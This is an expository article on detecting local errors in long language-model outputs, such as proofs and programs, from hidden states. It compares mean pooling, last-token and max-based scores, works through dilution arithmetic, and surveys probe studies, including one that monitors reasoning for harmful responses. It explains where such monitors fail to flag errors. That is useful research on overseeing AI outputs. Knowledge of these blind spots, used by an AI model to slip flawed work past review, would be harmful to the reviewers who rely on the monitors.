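# Finding local errors in long language-model outputs when one pooled vector hides them

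## Hidden states, pooled vectors and novelty scores

Local error detection in language-model outputs is the task of finding answers, programs and proofs that are wrong in one place but sound around it. It is needed wherever a model produces more than people can read and someone has to choose which outputs to review. Usually an automatic selector makes the choice by giving each output a single number, its output score, and sending the highest-scoring outputs to reviewers. Many selectors compute this score from the model's internal activity, which they first combine into one vector per output. If only one step in a hundred is wrong, that vector may hardly differ from the vector for a correct output, and the error then goes unreviewed.

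### A proof with one misquoted theorem

An example comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro about an equation with random forcing. The proof had to show that the equation has an invariant measure (a probability distribution that the random motion leaves unchanged) and that this measure is unique. The existence argument is correct, but the uniqueness argument relies on a published result that it states as holding everywhere, when the result holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). Closing that gap was the central difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error hard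 to isolate.

A selector has to decide whether that proof is worth an expert's time before any expert has read it. First Proof had thirty referees for thirty-nine submissions, which few organisations can match. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider the opposite situation, in which AI systems produce candidate solutions faster than experts can check them and one substantial error is enough to disqualify a candidate.

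Newer systems still produce both correct and incorrect work. In First Proof's third batch, from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems out of ten and the system ProofCouncil solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organisers could give an incorrect solution a negative mark, while a blank one scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this rule makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. Repeated automatic checks can also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that twelve independent rounds of AI checking found no error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture. A further check with OSVerify, the tool that Nie and colleagues built, found an error that affected three places in the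 argument.

### Tokens and hidden states

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, write it as $h_t^{(l)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ (with a slightly different index), where $t$ is the token's position, $l$ the layer and $d$ the width of the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used models with $d$ ranging from 3,584 (7 billion parameters) to 8,192 (70 billion). Early layers tend to hold low-level features of the text and later ones more abstract features, so building a detector requires choosing a layer. The formulas below assume a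 fixed layer and drop the $l$.

Most current language models work from left to right, using causal attention. When the network updates a token's vector, it can use only that token and the tokens before it (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*).

Suppose a proof of 3,000 tokens contains a wrong sentence that begins at token 2,000. The hidden states of the first 1,999 tokens are the same as if the sentence had been right. The states from token 2,000 onwards can differ, but not necessarily in a way a detector can use. If the mistake leads to a visible contradiction only at token 2,500, that contradiction cannot affect the state at token 2,000.

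The phrase "the hidden state of the wrong token" is ambiguous. The model generates token $t$ from the state at position $t-1$, so the phrase can mean either that state or the state at position $t$, which is computed with that token as input. Naagarajan and Streif, who study AI agents that act in steps, read the state just before each action because every step has that position, whatever the agent writes next.

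### One vector for a whole output

An output of $T$ tokens leaves $T$ hidden states at each layer. Pooling, in the sense that matters here, reduces them to a single vector. Mean pooling averages them:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The last-token summary keeps the final one and throws the rest away:

$$h_{\text{last}} = h_T$$

The argument for using the last token is that, under causal attention, only its state can draw on the entire output. Whether that state retains information about an error made two thousand tokens earlier has to be tested. Mean pooling gives each of the $T$ tokens the same weight, $1/T$, so it dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, as Hazenoot and colleagues point out.

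"Pooling" can also mean reducing many scores to one number, which is a different operation. In this sense, the detector scores each unit of the output separately, then combines the scores. A unit may be a token, a window of tokens, a line of code, a sentence, a reasoning step or an agent's action.

One reason to pool hidden states, despite the risk of hiding local errors, is that outputs differ in length. A forty-token answer and a four-thousand-token proof yield matrices of different shapes, but standard distance methods compare vectors of one fixed size.

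The other reason for pooling is storage. The Llama-8B model in Naagarajan and Streif's experiments produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for a 5,000-token output take up about 41 megabytes at a single layer, while their mean takes up 8 kilobytes. For an archive of 100,000 such outputs, the totals are 4.1 terabytes and 0.8 gigabytes. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) uses hidden states rather than attention weights because their size per token stays constant, whereas attention weights take more room per token as the sequence grows.

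### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how far a vector lies from the vectors of a reference set. For a review system, the natural reference set is trusted outputs, which people have good reason to believe are correct. The score can apply to a whole output or to a single unit.

The literature often uses two distances, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour. The Mahalanobis score of a new vector $z$ is $(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are a mean and a covariance matrix fitted to the reference vectors, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the reference vectors vary little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) computes nearest-neighbour distance by scaling all vectors to length one and taking the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th closest reference vector.

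The earlier standard method for language models combines mean pooling with Mahalanobis distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) averaged the final-layer hidden states over each output, fitted a Gaussian to these averages from the training data, and scored each new average by its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. They did the same for the input text. In one test, they used a news summarisation model trained on BBC articles and compared its summaries of BBC articles with its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The CNN or Daily Mail summary had the higher score in about 94% of random pairings. It had the higher perplexity, meaning that the model assigned lower probability to its words, in only 42%, which is worse than guessing.

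*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to learn how to pool, reports 63% rather than 94% for the same shift of publisher, using a mean-pooled Mahalanobis score on the outputs of a summariser trained on the same BBC data. The more important point for local errors is that Ren and colleagues set out to detect a difference that is probably spread throughout the output. A summary of an article from another publisher probably differs a little from the reference all the way through, so an average is a reasonable way to detect it, whereas one misquoted theorem in a long proof is confined to a single place.

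### Unusual is not the same as wrong

A high novelty score means that an output is unlike the reference, not that it contains an error. On the First Proof problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got wrong, ProofCouncil's entry took a different route from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. ChatGPT's proof contained no substantial new ideas. Mathematical originality does not necessarily show up as distance between hidden states, but if it did here, a novelty score would have sent the correct proof to the reviewer and let the wrong one pass.

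Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that feature distance only measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. When a dog was paired at random with an image from one of the trained classes, Mahalanobis distance scored the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. An error in a language model's output can likewise produce features that fall within the normal range.

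*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), a medical-imaging paper, found that methods based on feature distance were better than methods based on the model's confidence at spotting unusual inputs, but worse at spotting wrong predictions. These are image models, and language models may well behave differently. Still, a novelty detector meant for finding errors should be tested on known errors, because good results on unusual inputs are only weak evidence that it will catch errors.

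### Scores with and without labelled errors

Naagarajan and Streif built an unsupervised detector that uses no examples of failure. They recorded an agent's hidden states during customer-service tasks and computed the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over successful runs. They then measured how many standard deviations each coordinate lay from its mean at each step of a new run, and took the root mean square over coordinates as the step's score. The run's score is that of its highest-scoring step. Someone still has to identify the successful runs, but no one has to collect and label failures. With 64 trusted successes among 660 runs, a failed run scored higher than a successful one in 79% of pairs, which fell to 68% after they removed what transcript length could explain.

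A supervised probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, trained on hidden states labelled correct or incorrect. Klassert ran generated programs against test suites, labelled them by the results, and trained probes on their hidden states. The best probe used a single token's hidden state and ranked the correct program above the incorrect one in about 90% of pairs on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used a simpler method. They subtracted the average hidden state of incorrect programs from that of correct ones, then scored each new program by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

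A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but an unsupervised score such as a plain distance may miss that information, because it adds up deviations in thousands of directions, most of which may have nothing to do with errors. Li and colleagues measured this effect in their image models, where restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its ranking accuracy by more than ten percentage points on average. Finding those directions, however, required examples of the outliers they wanted to detect.

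Training on labels does not guarantee a better detector. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a supervised probe did worse than the unsupervised distance, and Klassert's probes lost accuracy in some settings that differed from their training settings.

### AUROC, false positive rate and precision

The percentages of correctly ordered pairs quoted so far are all AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For error detection, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

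Suppose a selector gives two bad outputs scores of 9 and 4, and three good outputs scores of 7, 3 and 2. The bad output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good output (the exception is 4 against 7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The selector needs a threshold to turn scores into flags. At a threshold of 6, it flags the outputs that scored 9 and 7. One of them is bad, so precision is 50%. The other is one of the three good outputs, so the false positive rate is 33%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 also catches the second bad output, which raises precision to 67% and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because it covers all thresholds.

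That breadth is also its weakness. A review team works at one threshold, usually a strict one, and Nie and colleagues object that AUROC does not directly describe performance in that region. (Readers of their paper should know that they treat valid solutions as the positive class. What they call the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that the system flags, the false positive rate in the example.)

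Precision, unlike the other two measures, depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a selector flags 60% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it flags 180 of them and 70 good ones, so precision is 72%. If only 20 are bad, it flags 12 of them and 98 good ones, so precision drops to 11% and a reviewer opens about nine flagged outputs to find one with an error. Naagarajan and Streif, whose main results also allow the monitor to flag 10% of good runs, conclude that the monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

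## How far one bad step moves the average

The averages of good outputs vary, and a detector has to distinguish the small shift caused by one bad step from that variation. Averaging also shrinks the variation, but more slowly than it shrinks the shift.

### One bad step among many

Suppose an output has $T$ units and a detector computes one number for each, such as how far the unit's hidden state lies along a fixed direction. In a good output, these numbers are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A bad output is the same, except that one unit's number is shifted up by $d$ standard deviations.

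The bad unit raises the average by $d/T$. The noise follows from adding variances: the sum of $T$ independent numbers with variance 1 has variance $T$, so their average has variance $T/T^2 = 1/T$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing the shift by the noise gives the standardised shift:

$$\frac{d/T}{1/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

If $k$ units each shift by $d$, the result is $kd/\sqrt{T}$. When the scores of good and bad outputs are normally distributed with equal spread and means $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

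If one step in a 100-step proof scores 6 standard deviations above the mean, it is easy to spot by itself, because a normal score exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. But it raises the average by only 0.06 against noise of 0.1, a standardised shift of 0.6, which gives an AUROC of about 0.66. In a 9-step proof, the same error gives a shift of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. In a 400-step proof, it gives a shift of 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.58. For the 100-step proof to reach an AUROC of 0.92, the bad step would have to score 20 standard deviations above the mean.

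The average has an AUROC of 0.66, but if a review team can tolerate flags on only 1% of good outputs, the average catches only about 4% of the bad ones.

This arithmetic applies whether we average hidden states or their scores, as long as the score is a weighted sum of coordinates. Projecting the average hidden state onto a direction gives the same number as projecting each state and averaging the projections. This does not generally hold for distances, as shown below.

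Real steps also differ in length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026), which studies long-text embeddings, rewrites a weighted average over tokens as a weighted average over sentences. Under mean pooling, a sentence's weight is its share of the tokens. A wrong 10-token line in a 3,000-token proof therefore has a weight of 1/300, even if the proof has only 100 steps.

### Few strong signals or many weak ones

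A detector could instead keep only the highest unit score. The largest of 100 normal scores is about 2.5 on average, so a score of 6 stands out. The AUROC is about 0.999, and the detector catches about 99% of bad outputs at a 1% false positive rate. With 400 steps, the AUROC is still about 0.998, because the largest normal score grows slowly with length.

Now suppose the whole proof is slightly off and all 100 steps shift by 0.5. The standardised shift of the average is $100 \times 0.5/10 = 5$, which separates good proofs from bad ones almost perfectly. The maximum rises by only 0.5, which is not much more than its ordinary variation between good proofs.

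| Affected steps out of 100 | Shift of each | AUROC of the average | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.80 |

The best rule depends on how many units an error affects and how strongly, and anyone who builds a selector before seeing any errors has to guess both.

Statisticians have worked out where the changeover lies. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compared the maximum with the sum of squared scores when a single unit has shifted. The sum of squares needs a shift of about $T^{1/4}$ to work reliably, and the maximum needs about $\sqrt{2\log T}$. By the derivation above, the plain average needs a shift well above $\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 tokens, these three thresholds are 10, 4.3 and 100. For 100 steps they are 3.2, 3.0 and 10, so squaring the scores before adding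 them already recovers most of the loss. (These are growth rates, so the exact figures should not be taken too literally.)

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) covers the case where several units shift, each by less than the largest scores that chance produces. If fewer than about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ units have shifted, the effect is too small to show up in a sum. The maximum is as good as any test when fewer than about $T^{1/4}$ have shifted. Between those limits, it performs worse than higher criticism, which compares the number of high scores with the number expected by chance. The limits are about 10 and 3 for 100 steps, and 100 and 10 for 10,000 tokens. A wrong sentence of 50 tokens in a 10,000-token output would fall between them, so neither the average nor the maximum would be the best choice.

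Watermarking, which plants a faint statistical signal in the tokens a model generates, provides a test on real text. The usual detectors add up a score per token. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced 5% of the tokens in 400-token texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, replacing random tokens with synonyms cut the detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% with the strongest signals cut it to 30.2%, so a small minority of tokens supplied much of the evidence. They also proved that when signals are rare and weak, a detector that adds up scores needs a larger share of signal-carrying tokens than the best possible test does. The theory suits watermarking unusually well because the scores of unwatermarked text are independent by design.

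Evidence from hidden states is more mixed but supports the same conclusion. Hazenoot and colleagues compared three ways of pooling hidden states to detect environmental, social and governance content in text. The last-token summary did best on the environmental task. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, did best on the other two. They suggest that max pooling captured a few strong signals, but warn that it is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adopts a rule that selects the highest-scoring token, for cases where harmful content fills only a small part of a long context.

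### Correlated tokens

The noise of the average falls to $1/\sqrt{T}$ only if the units are independent. If $\rho_j$ is the correlation between units $j$ positions apart, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{T}\right)\rho_j\right)$$

a standard formula that *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) sets out for simulation data. Writing $\tau$ for the bracket, the standardised shift becomes $d/\sqrt{T\tau}$.

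Suppose neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step apart. For 100 steps, $\tau$ is about 3, so the average is as noisy as that of 34 independent steps. The bad step still has a weight of only 1/100, so its standardised shift drops from 0.6 to 0.35 and the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.60.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026, *Deep Latents, Long Memory*) measured such correlations in five language models reading ordinary English text. In the shallowest layers, the correlation between tokens disappears within a few positions. Deeper layers have higher correlations at any given distance, and in the deepest the correlation levels off at a plateau across the whole context. The plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens of each text, so it must come from an offset that all tokens of a text share rather than from a correlation that decays slowly with distance.

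A shared offset hurts mean pooling more than correlation between neighbouring steps does, because averaging does not reduce it. If a tenth of each step's variance comes from an offset common to the whole output, the variance of the average is $0.1 + 0.9/T$. Its standard deviation therefore never falls below about 0.32, however long the output is, while the signal shrinks as $1/T$. The AUROC of the running example is 0.55 at 100 steps and 0.51 at 400. The offset also hurts in the case that favoured averaging, where all 100 steps are shifted by 0.5, and lowers the AUROC from near-perfect to about 0.86.

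A detector that scores steps separately can remove the offset by subtracting the output's mean from every step, much as Cagnetta and Acevedo did to remove the plateau. This doesn't work with mean pooling, because the pooled vector is itself the output's mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero.

The figure of one tenth is invented. Cagnetta and Acevedo's correlations combine all coordinates of the hidden state, and the direction in which an error shows up may be more or less correlated than the full state. Their correlations also show that the shared offset grows with depth, which is a reason to test middle layers as well as the last ones.

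### Distances in thousands of dimensions

So far we have assumed that the direction of the error is known. A Mahalanobis distance instead adds up squared deviations in all $D$ directions. For a normal vector from the reference distribution, the squared distance is a sum of $D$ squared standard normal numbers. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so the total has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. At $D = 4096$, this noise is about 90.

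Consider a much larger error than before, a step that lies 30 standard deviations out in one direction. It adds $30^2 = 900$ to the step's squared distance, ten times the noise. What remains of that depends on where the averaging happens:

- If the detector averages the hidden states of 100 steps first, the shift falls to 0.3 while the noise in each direction falls to 0.1. The standardised shift is 3, which adds only 9 to the squared distance, against noise of 90. The AUROC is about 0.53.
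- If it computes a squared distance for each step and then averages the distances, the error again adds 9, but averaging has reduced the noise to 9 as well. The AUROC is about 0.76.
- If it computes the distances and keeps the largest, the bad step stands out at ten standard deviations.

A detector that knew the right direction could have used the averaged hidden states, because a shift of 3 standard deviations in a single direction gives an AUROC of 0.98. The information survives pooling in this example, but the distance also includes noise from 4,095 irrelevant directions, which hides the shift. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, in general, a test based on a sum of squares becomes powerless as the squared shift becomes small relative to the square root of the number of dimensions.

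Scoring steps separately is therefore not always enough. In the running example, the bad step lies 6 standard deviations out, which adds 36 to its squared distance. That is only 0.4 times the noise, so even the largest of 100 step distances will usually belong to a normal step. If the detector could narrow the space to 50 directions that included the right one, the noise would drop to 10 and the bad step's 36 would be 3.6 times the noise.

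### Deviations that cancel

Averaging can also remove a signal completely. Suppose a normal output has two steps that both score 0, and a bad one has steps that score +6 and −6. Both averages are 0, so no threshold on the average can tell the outputs apart. A detector that measures each step's distance from the normal score before averaging would still register the two deviations, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel.

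Hofmann and colleagues built a two-dimensional version. Each normal sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each abnormal sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The means of both kinds cluster around the origin, so a mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance cannot separate them. Max pooling of the coordinates also fails, because both kinds have a maximum near 1 in each coordinate. Only the combination of coordinates within a token is abnormal, so a detector has to use each token's coordinates together. Hofmann and colleagues' learned pooling separated the two kinds perfectly.

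The example shows only that cancellation is possible. In thousands of dimensions, two deviations are unlikely to be exact opposites. Partial cancellation in the few directions a detector relies on seems more plausible, and would make the signal weaker than $d/\sqrt{T}$ predicts.

### Assumptions that real hidden states break

The independence assumption fails most clearly. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct each hidden state from those before it, and found that a context of 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of its variance. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 vectors would account for only about 12% by chance.

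The model also holds only if normal units follow the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues found that hidden states occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the correlations between them change with position. A detector that uses one mean and one standard deviation for all positions may therefore flag a normal token as unusual because it comes late in the text.

Noise also isn't equal across tokens, and the differences can be very large. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe "massive activations", a few tokens whose hidden states are ten to a hundred times longer than those of any other token. The first token of a text is always one of them, and Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second, often a digit. In an average over 100 tokens, a state 100 times longer than the rest can outweigh all the others together, and a maximum may select it whether or not the output contains an error.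 For one analysis, they dropped every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the layer's median, which removed less than 1% of tokens in every model. A detector could use the same filter, but it might discard a token that matters.

The derivation's last assumption, that the error affects only a single step, makes it too pessimistic. Under causal attention, a mistake can also alter the hidden states that follow. If the bad step in the running example also shifted each of the next ten steps by 2 in the same direction, the standardised shift of the average would rise from 0.6 to 2.6, and the AUROC from 0.66 to about 0.97.

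## When a single vector still carries the error

A mistake that later steps build on is easier to detect than the dilution formula suggests, because it changes more than one hidden state. If an early step of a derivation gives a sum as 51 instead of 15, every later step that uses the number also differs from the correct version. The average and the last token's hidden state may then both keep a detectable trace of the error. This is the best argument for storing only one vector per output.

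### How an error reaches later hidden states

An error can spread through the text. The model generates each step from everything written so far, so a wrong number becomes an input to later calculations.

An error can also spread inside the network without changing any later words. Attention weights earlier tokens by their content, so it can give one wrong token in a 3,000-token proof a weight of 0.5 if that token matters for what comes next, while mean pooling always gives it 1/3,000. Training pushes the network to carry forward whatever helps predict the following tokens, which may include signs of an error but isn't guaranteed to.

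The earlier example, in which an error also shifted the next ten steps, has a general form. If the bad step is shifted by $d$ standard deviations and each of the $m$ steps after it by $a$ in the same direction, the standardised shift of the average is

$$\frac{d + am}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With $d = 6$, $a = 0.5$ and an error at step 50 of 100, the standardised shift is 3.1 and the AUROC is 0.99, up from 0.66 without propagation. If the error always falls halfway through, $m$ grows in proportion to $T$. The shift then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in long outputs, so the error becomes easier to find as length increases instead of being diluted.

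This depends heavily on where the error falls. If it falls at step 95, only five steps follow it and the AUROC is 0.73. It also depends on the steps being independent. If a tenth of each step's variance comes from an offset shared across the whole output, the AUROC for the halfway error drops from 0.99 to 0.75, and longer outputs stop helping.

### A planted wrong number in short arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) provide the cleanest evidence that one vector can register a local error. They used templates to generate 500 arithmetic word problems of two to four steps, then built 1,400 worked solutions to them, 900 of which contain a planted wrong result. The wrong result might be one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, or it might come from using the wrong operator or percentage.

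Linear probes were trained on pairs of contexts that were identical except for the answer to the first step, which was right in one and wrong in the other. The probes distinguished the two using either the mean hidden state or the last token's hidden state. The experiment covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. At the best layer, AUROCs were 0.985 to 0.994 for the last token and 0.980 to 0.997 for the mean.

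Because both contexts in a pair pose the same problem, the probe cannot succeed by detecting hard problems. It also responds to the wrong value itself. When Goel and colleagues had the model regenerate the wrong step, the probe flagged 32–39% of error traces, down from 96–100%.

For three correct and three incorrect traces, they also recomputed the average after every token. The incorrect traces crossed the detection threshold once the wrong number entered the average, and stayed above it. The correct ones sometimes crossed it early but then settled below it. But these texts are very short. Qwen3-4B's own continuations averaged 18 tokens, or 90 with extended reasoning, so a wrong number makes up a sizeable part of the average.

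The planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. On one model, the mean reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is. Averaging those vectors amounts to counting words, so much of the mean's signal could come from unusual numbers and units, without any comparison of the numbers with the problem. Deeper layers do better. A probe trained on four kinds of error still detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.91, even when the fifth was a result only one too high. But the templates draw their numbers from fixed lists, so even a result that is off by one may look unusual, whereas a misquoted theorem need not contain any unusual words.

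The same probes could not predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Every trace in that comparison contains an error, so a probe that responds to errors has little basis for telling the traces apart. The sample may also have been small. The behavioural tests used 258 traces per model, three for each problem, and the models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without a planted error. If the prediction test used the same problems, fewer than 30 answers per model could have gone from right to wrong.

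### The last token of a generated program

Klassert studied errors that models made themselves. Four open models wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, which require calls to common Python libraries. He discarded answers without a program and trained probes on the final-layer hidden state of a single token. He kept all answers to a problem in the same data split, so a probe could not score well by remembering problems from training. Probes built as small neural networks and as ensembles of decision trees scored within 0.02 of each other.

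The table gives AUROCs for four of his settings. "Instruct" is the version of BigCodeBench with short instructions. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sequence one vector at a time.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token of answer | LiveCodeBench, last code token | LiveCodeBench, LSTM over all code tokens | BigCodeBench-Instruct, last code token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
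| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Late positions usually did best, as expected if the last token summarises the program. Klassert attributes the much lower performance on BigCodeBench-Instruct to harder tasks that leave more requirements unstated.

The LSTM, which had access to every token, beat the best single token in only one of eight cases across both benchmarks, by 0.001, and did worse for all four models on LiveCodeBench. It should have done better if errors left local traces absent from the last token's state. Keeping only the states at line ends helped three models on BigCodeBench-Instruct, by at most 0.03, but hurt performance on LiveCodeBench. Joining the states of the first and last tokens gave no consistent gain either.

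This supports using the last token, though less strongly than it seems. An LSTM has more to learn than a single-token probe, and it fell furthest behind the probe with Nemotron, which had only 663 wrong programs on LiveCodeBench, about 400 of them for training. More examples might have changed the result. Klassert also did not test averages of hidden states, so his results don't show whether the last token works better than the mean.

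Klassert then tried selecting informative tokens by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. With Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, an LSTM restricted to high-entropy tokens had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.896 for low-entropy tokens and 0.903 for the best single token. He suggests that high entropy often marks a choice between harmless alternatives. The state at a low-entropy token can carry information about an earlier mistake, so the higher AUROC for these tokens does not show that errors occur there.

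Finding the faulty line was harder. To get labels, Klassert had another model repair each wrong program with as few edits as possible and counted the edited lines as faulty. The labels matched the bug in nearly 90% of 100 manually checked samples. When the data mixed correct and incorrect programs, line scores had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty lines found, stayed below 0.32 even after he tuned the threshold.

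In programs already known to be wrong, the three highest-scoring lines included a faulty one 81% of the time for Qwen3-Coder and 71% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 59% and 38% for a random ranking. These rates were higher because faulty lines were more common. The AUROCs stayed in a similar range, so the probes were no better at ranking lines. In Qwen3-Coder's wrong programs, 42% of lines counted as faulty, so many of these faults (or their repairs) were not local. GPT-OSS-20B's figure of 17% is closer to the case of a local error, and its probe beat chance by a wider margin. Line scores like these could guide a reviewer after another method has selected the program.

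### Predictions that come before the mistake

The first-token column in the table casts doubt on the idea that these probes detect errors. At that point the model has processed the problem and written one token of its answer. Under causal attention, its state cannot contain information about a bug in code the model has not yet written, but probes on that state still reach AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86.

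The probe may instead be recognising hard problems. In one of Klassert's Qwen3-Coder datasets, easy problems made up 43% of all programs but only 11% of the wrong ones. Moving the probe from the first token to the last code token raises AUROC on LiveCodeBench by 0.04 to 0.09. That gain could come from the program itself, though some of it may reflect other properties such as length.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar early signal in mathematics. They trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state in solutions to 100 competition problems, with the correctness of the final answer as the label. On 200 other problems, the AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. They also compared different parts of the solution, using 89 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B:

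| What the output score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First step only | 0.787 |
| Last step only | 0.754 |
| Last token of the full solution | 0.800 |
| Highest step score | 0.800 |
| Mean of the step scores | 0.827 |

The bottom row pools scores rather than hidden states, but the difference is small for this probe. The probe is a weighted sum followed by a function that maps the result to a score between 0 and 1, so averaging its scores is close to scoring the average of the steps' hidden states. The mean therefore did well here. But 89 solutions are too few to rank these options. The 95% confidence interval for the highest step score runs from 0.70 to 0.88, and the last-token probe for the same model scored 0.95 on the larger set.

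Yuan and colleagues also compared solutions to the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. Qwen2.5-3B had 18 such problems, and its incorrect solutions scored on average 0.55 standard deviations higher than its correct ones. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For three other models, the same conversion gives 0.54 to 0.69. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, incorrect solutions scored slightly lower than correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and only 14 problems qualified.

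These are rough figures from small samples, but the drop from 0.95 to about 0.65 suggests that much of the probe's success comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. That is still useful in a review queue, because models get hard problems wrong more often. It does not help a reviewer choose between two proofs of the same hard theorem when only one misquotes a result.

Some of the signal seems to build up as errors accumulate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the average scores of incorrect and correct solutions grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution progressed, but in Qwen2.5-3B it was largest at the first step. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, by Sun, Dong and colleagues, found that the hidden states of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions follow similar paths in early steps and diverge in late ones. Error propagation would produce that pattern, which favours late tokens over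 the mean because the mean includes the early steps, where correct and incorrect solutions look alike.

### A collapse of mean pooling that was a rounding error

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states of a prompt and the reasoning that followed to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. An earlier version reported that mean pooling and the last-token summary performed close to chance, while max pooling reached AUROCs of up to 0.95, which seemed to be very clear evidence of dilution in longer outputs.

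The result for mean pooling has since been traced to the number format. The mean-pooled probe made its prediction by comparing two class scores that differed by only about 1, but each score contained a squared Mahalanobis term in the thousands. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference. With 32-bit numbers, the average AUROC over seven models and four kinds of training data was 0.913 for mean pooling, 0.925 for max pooling and 0.720 for the last token. Anyone who computes Mahalanobis distances in thousands of dimensions could run into the same problem, which looks just like dilution.

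Even the corrected comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. For max pooling, a trained neural network transformed each token's hidden state before taking the maximum of each coordinate. Mean and last-token pooling used a simpler classifier that fitted Gaussians to the untransformed states. Mean and max pooling nearly tied, but either could be better if the rest of the method were the same.

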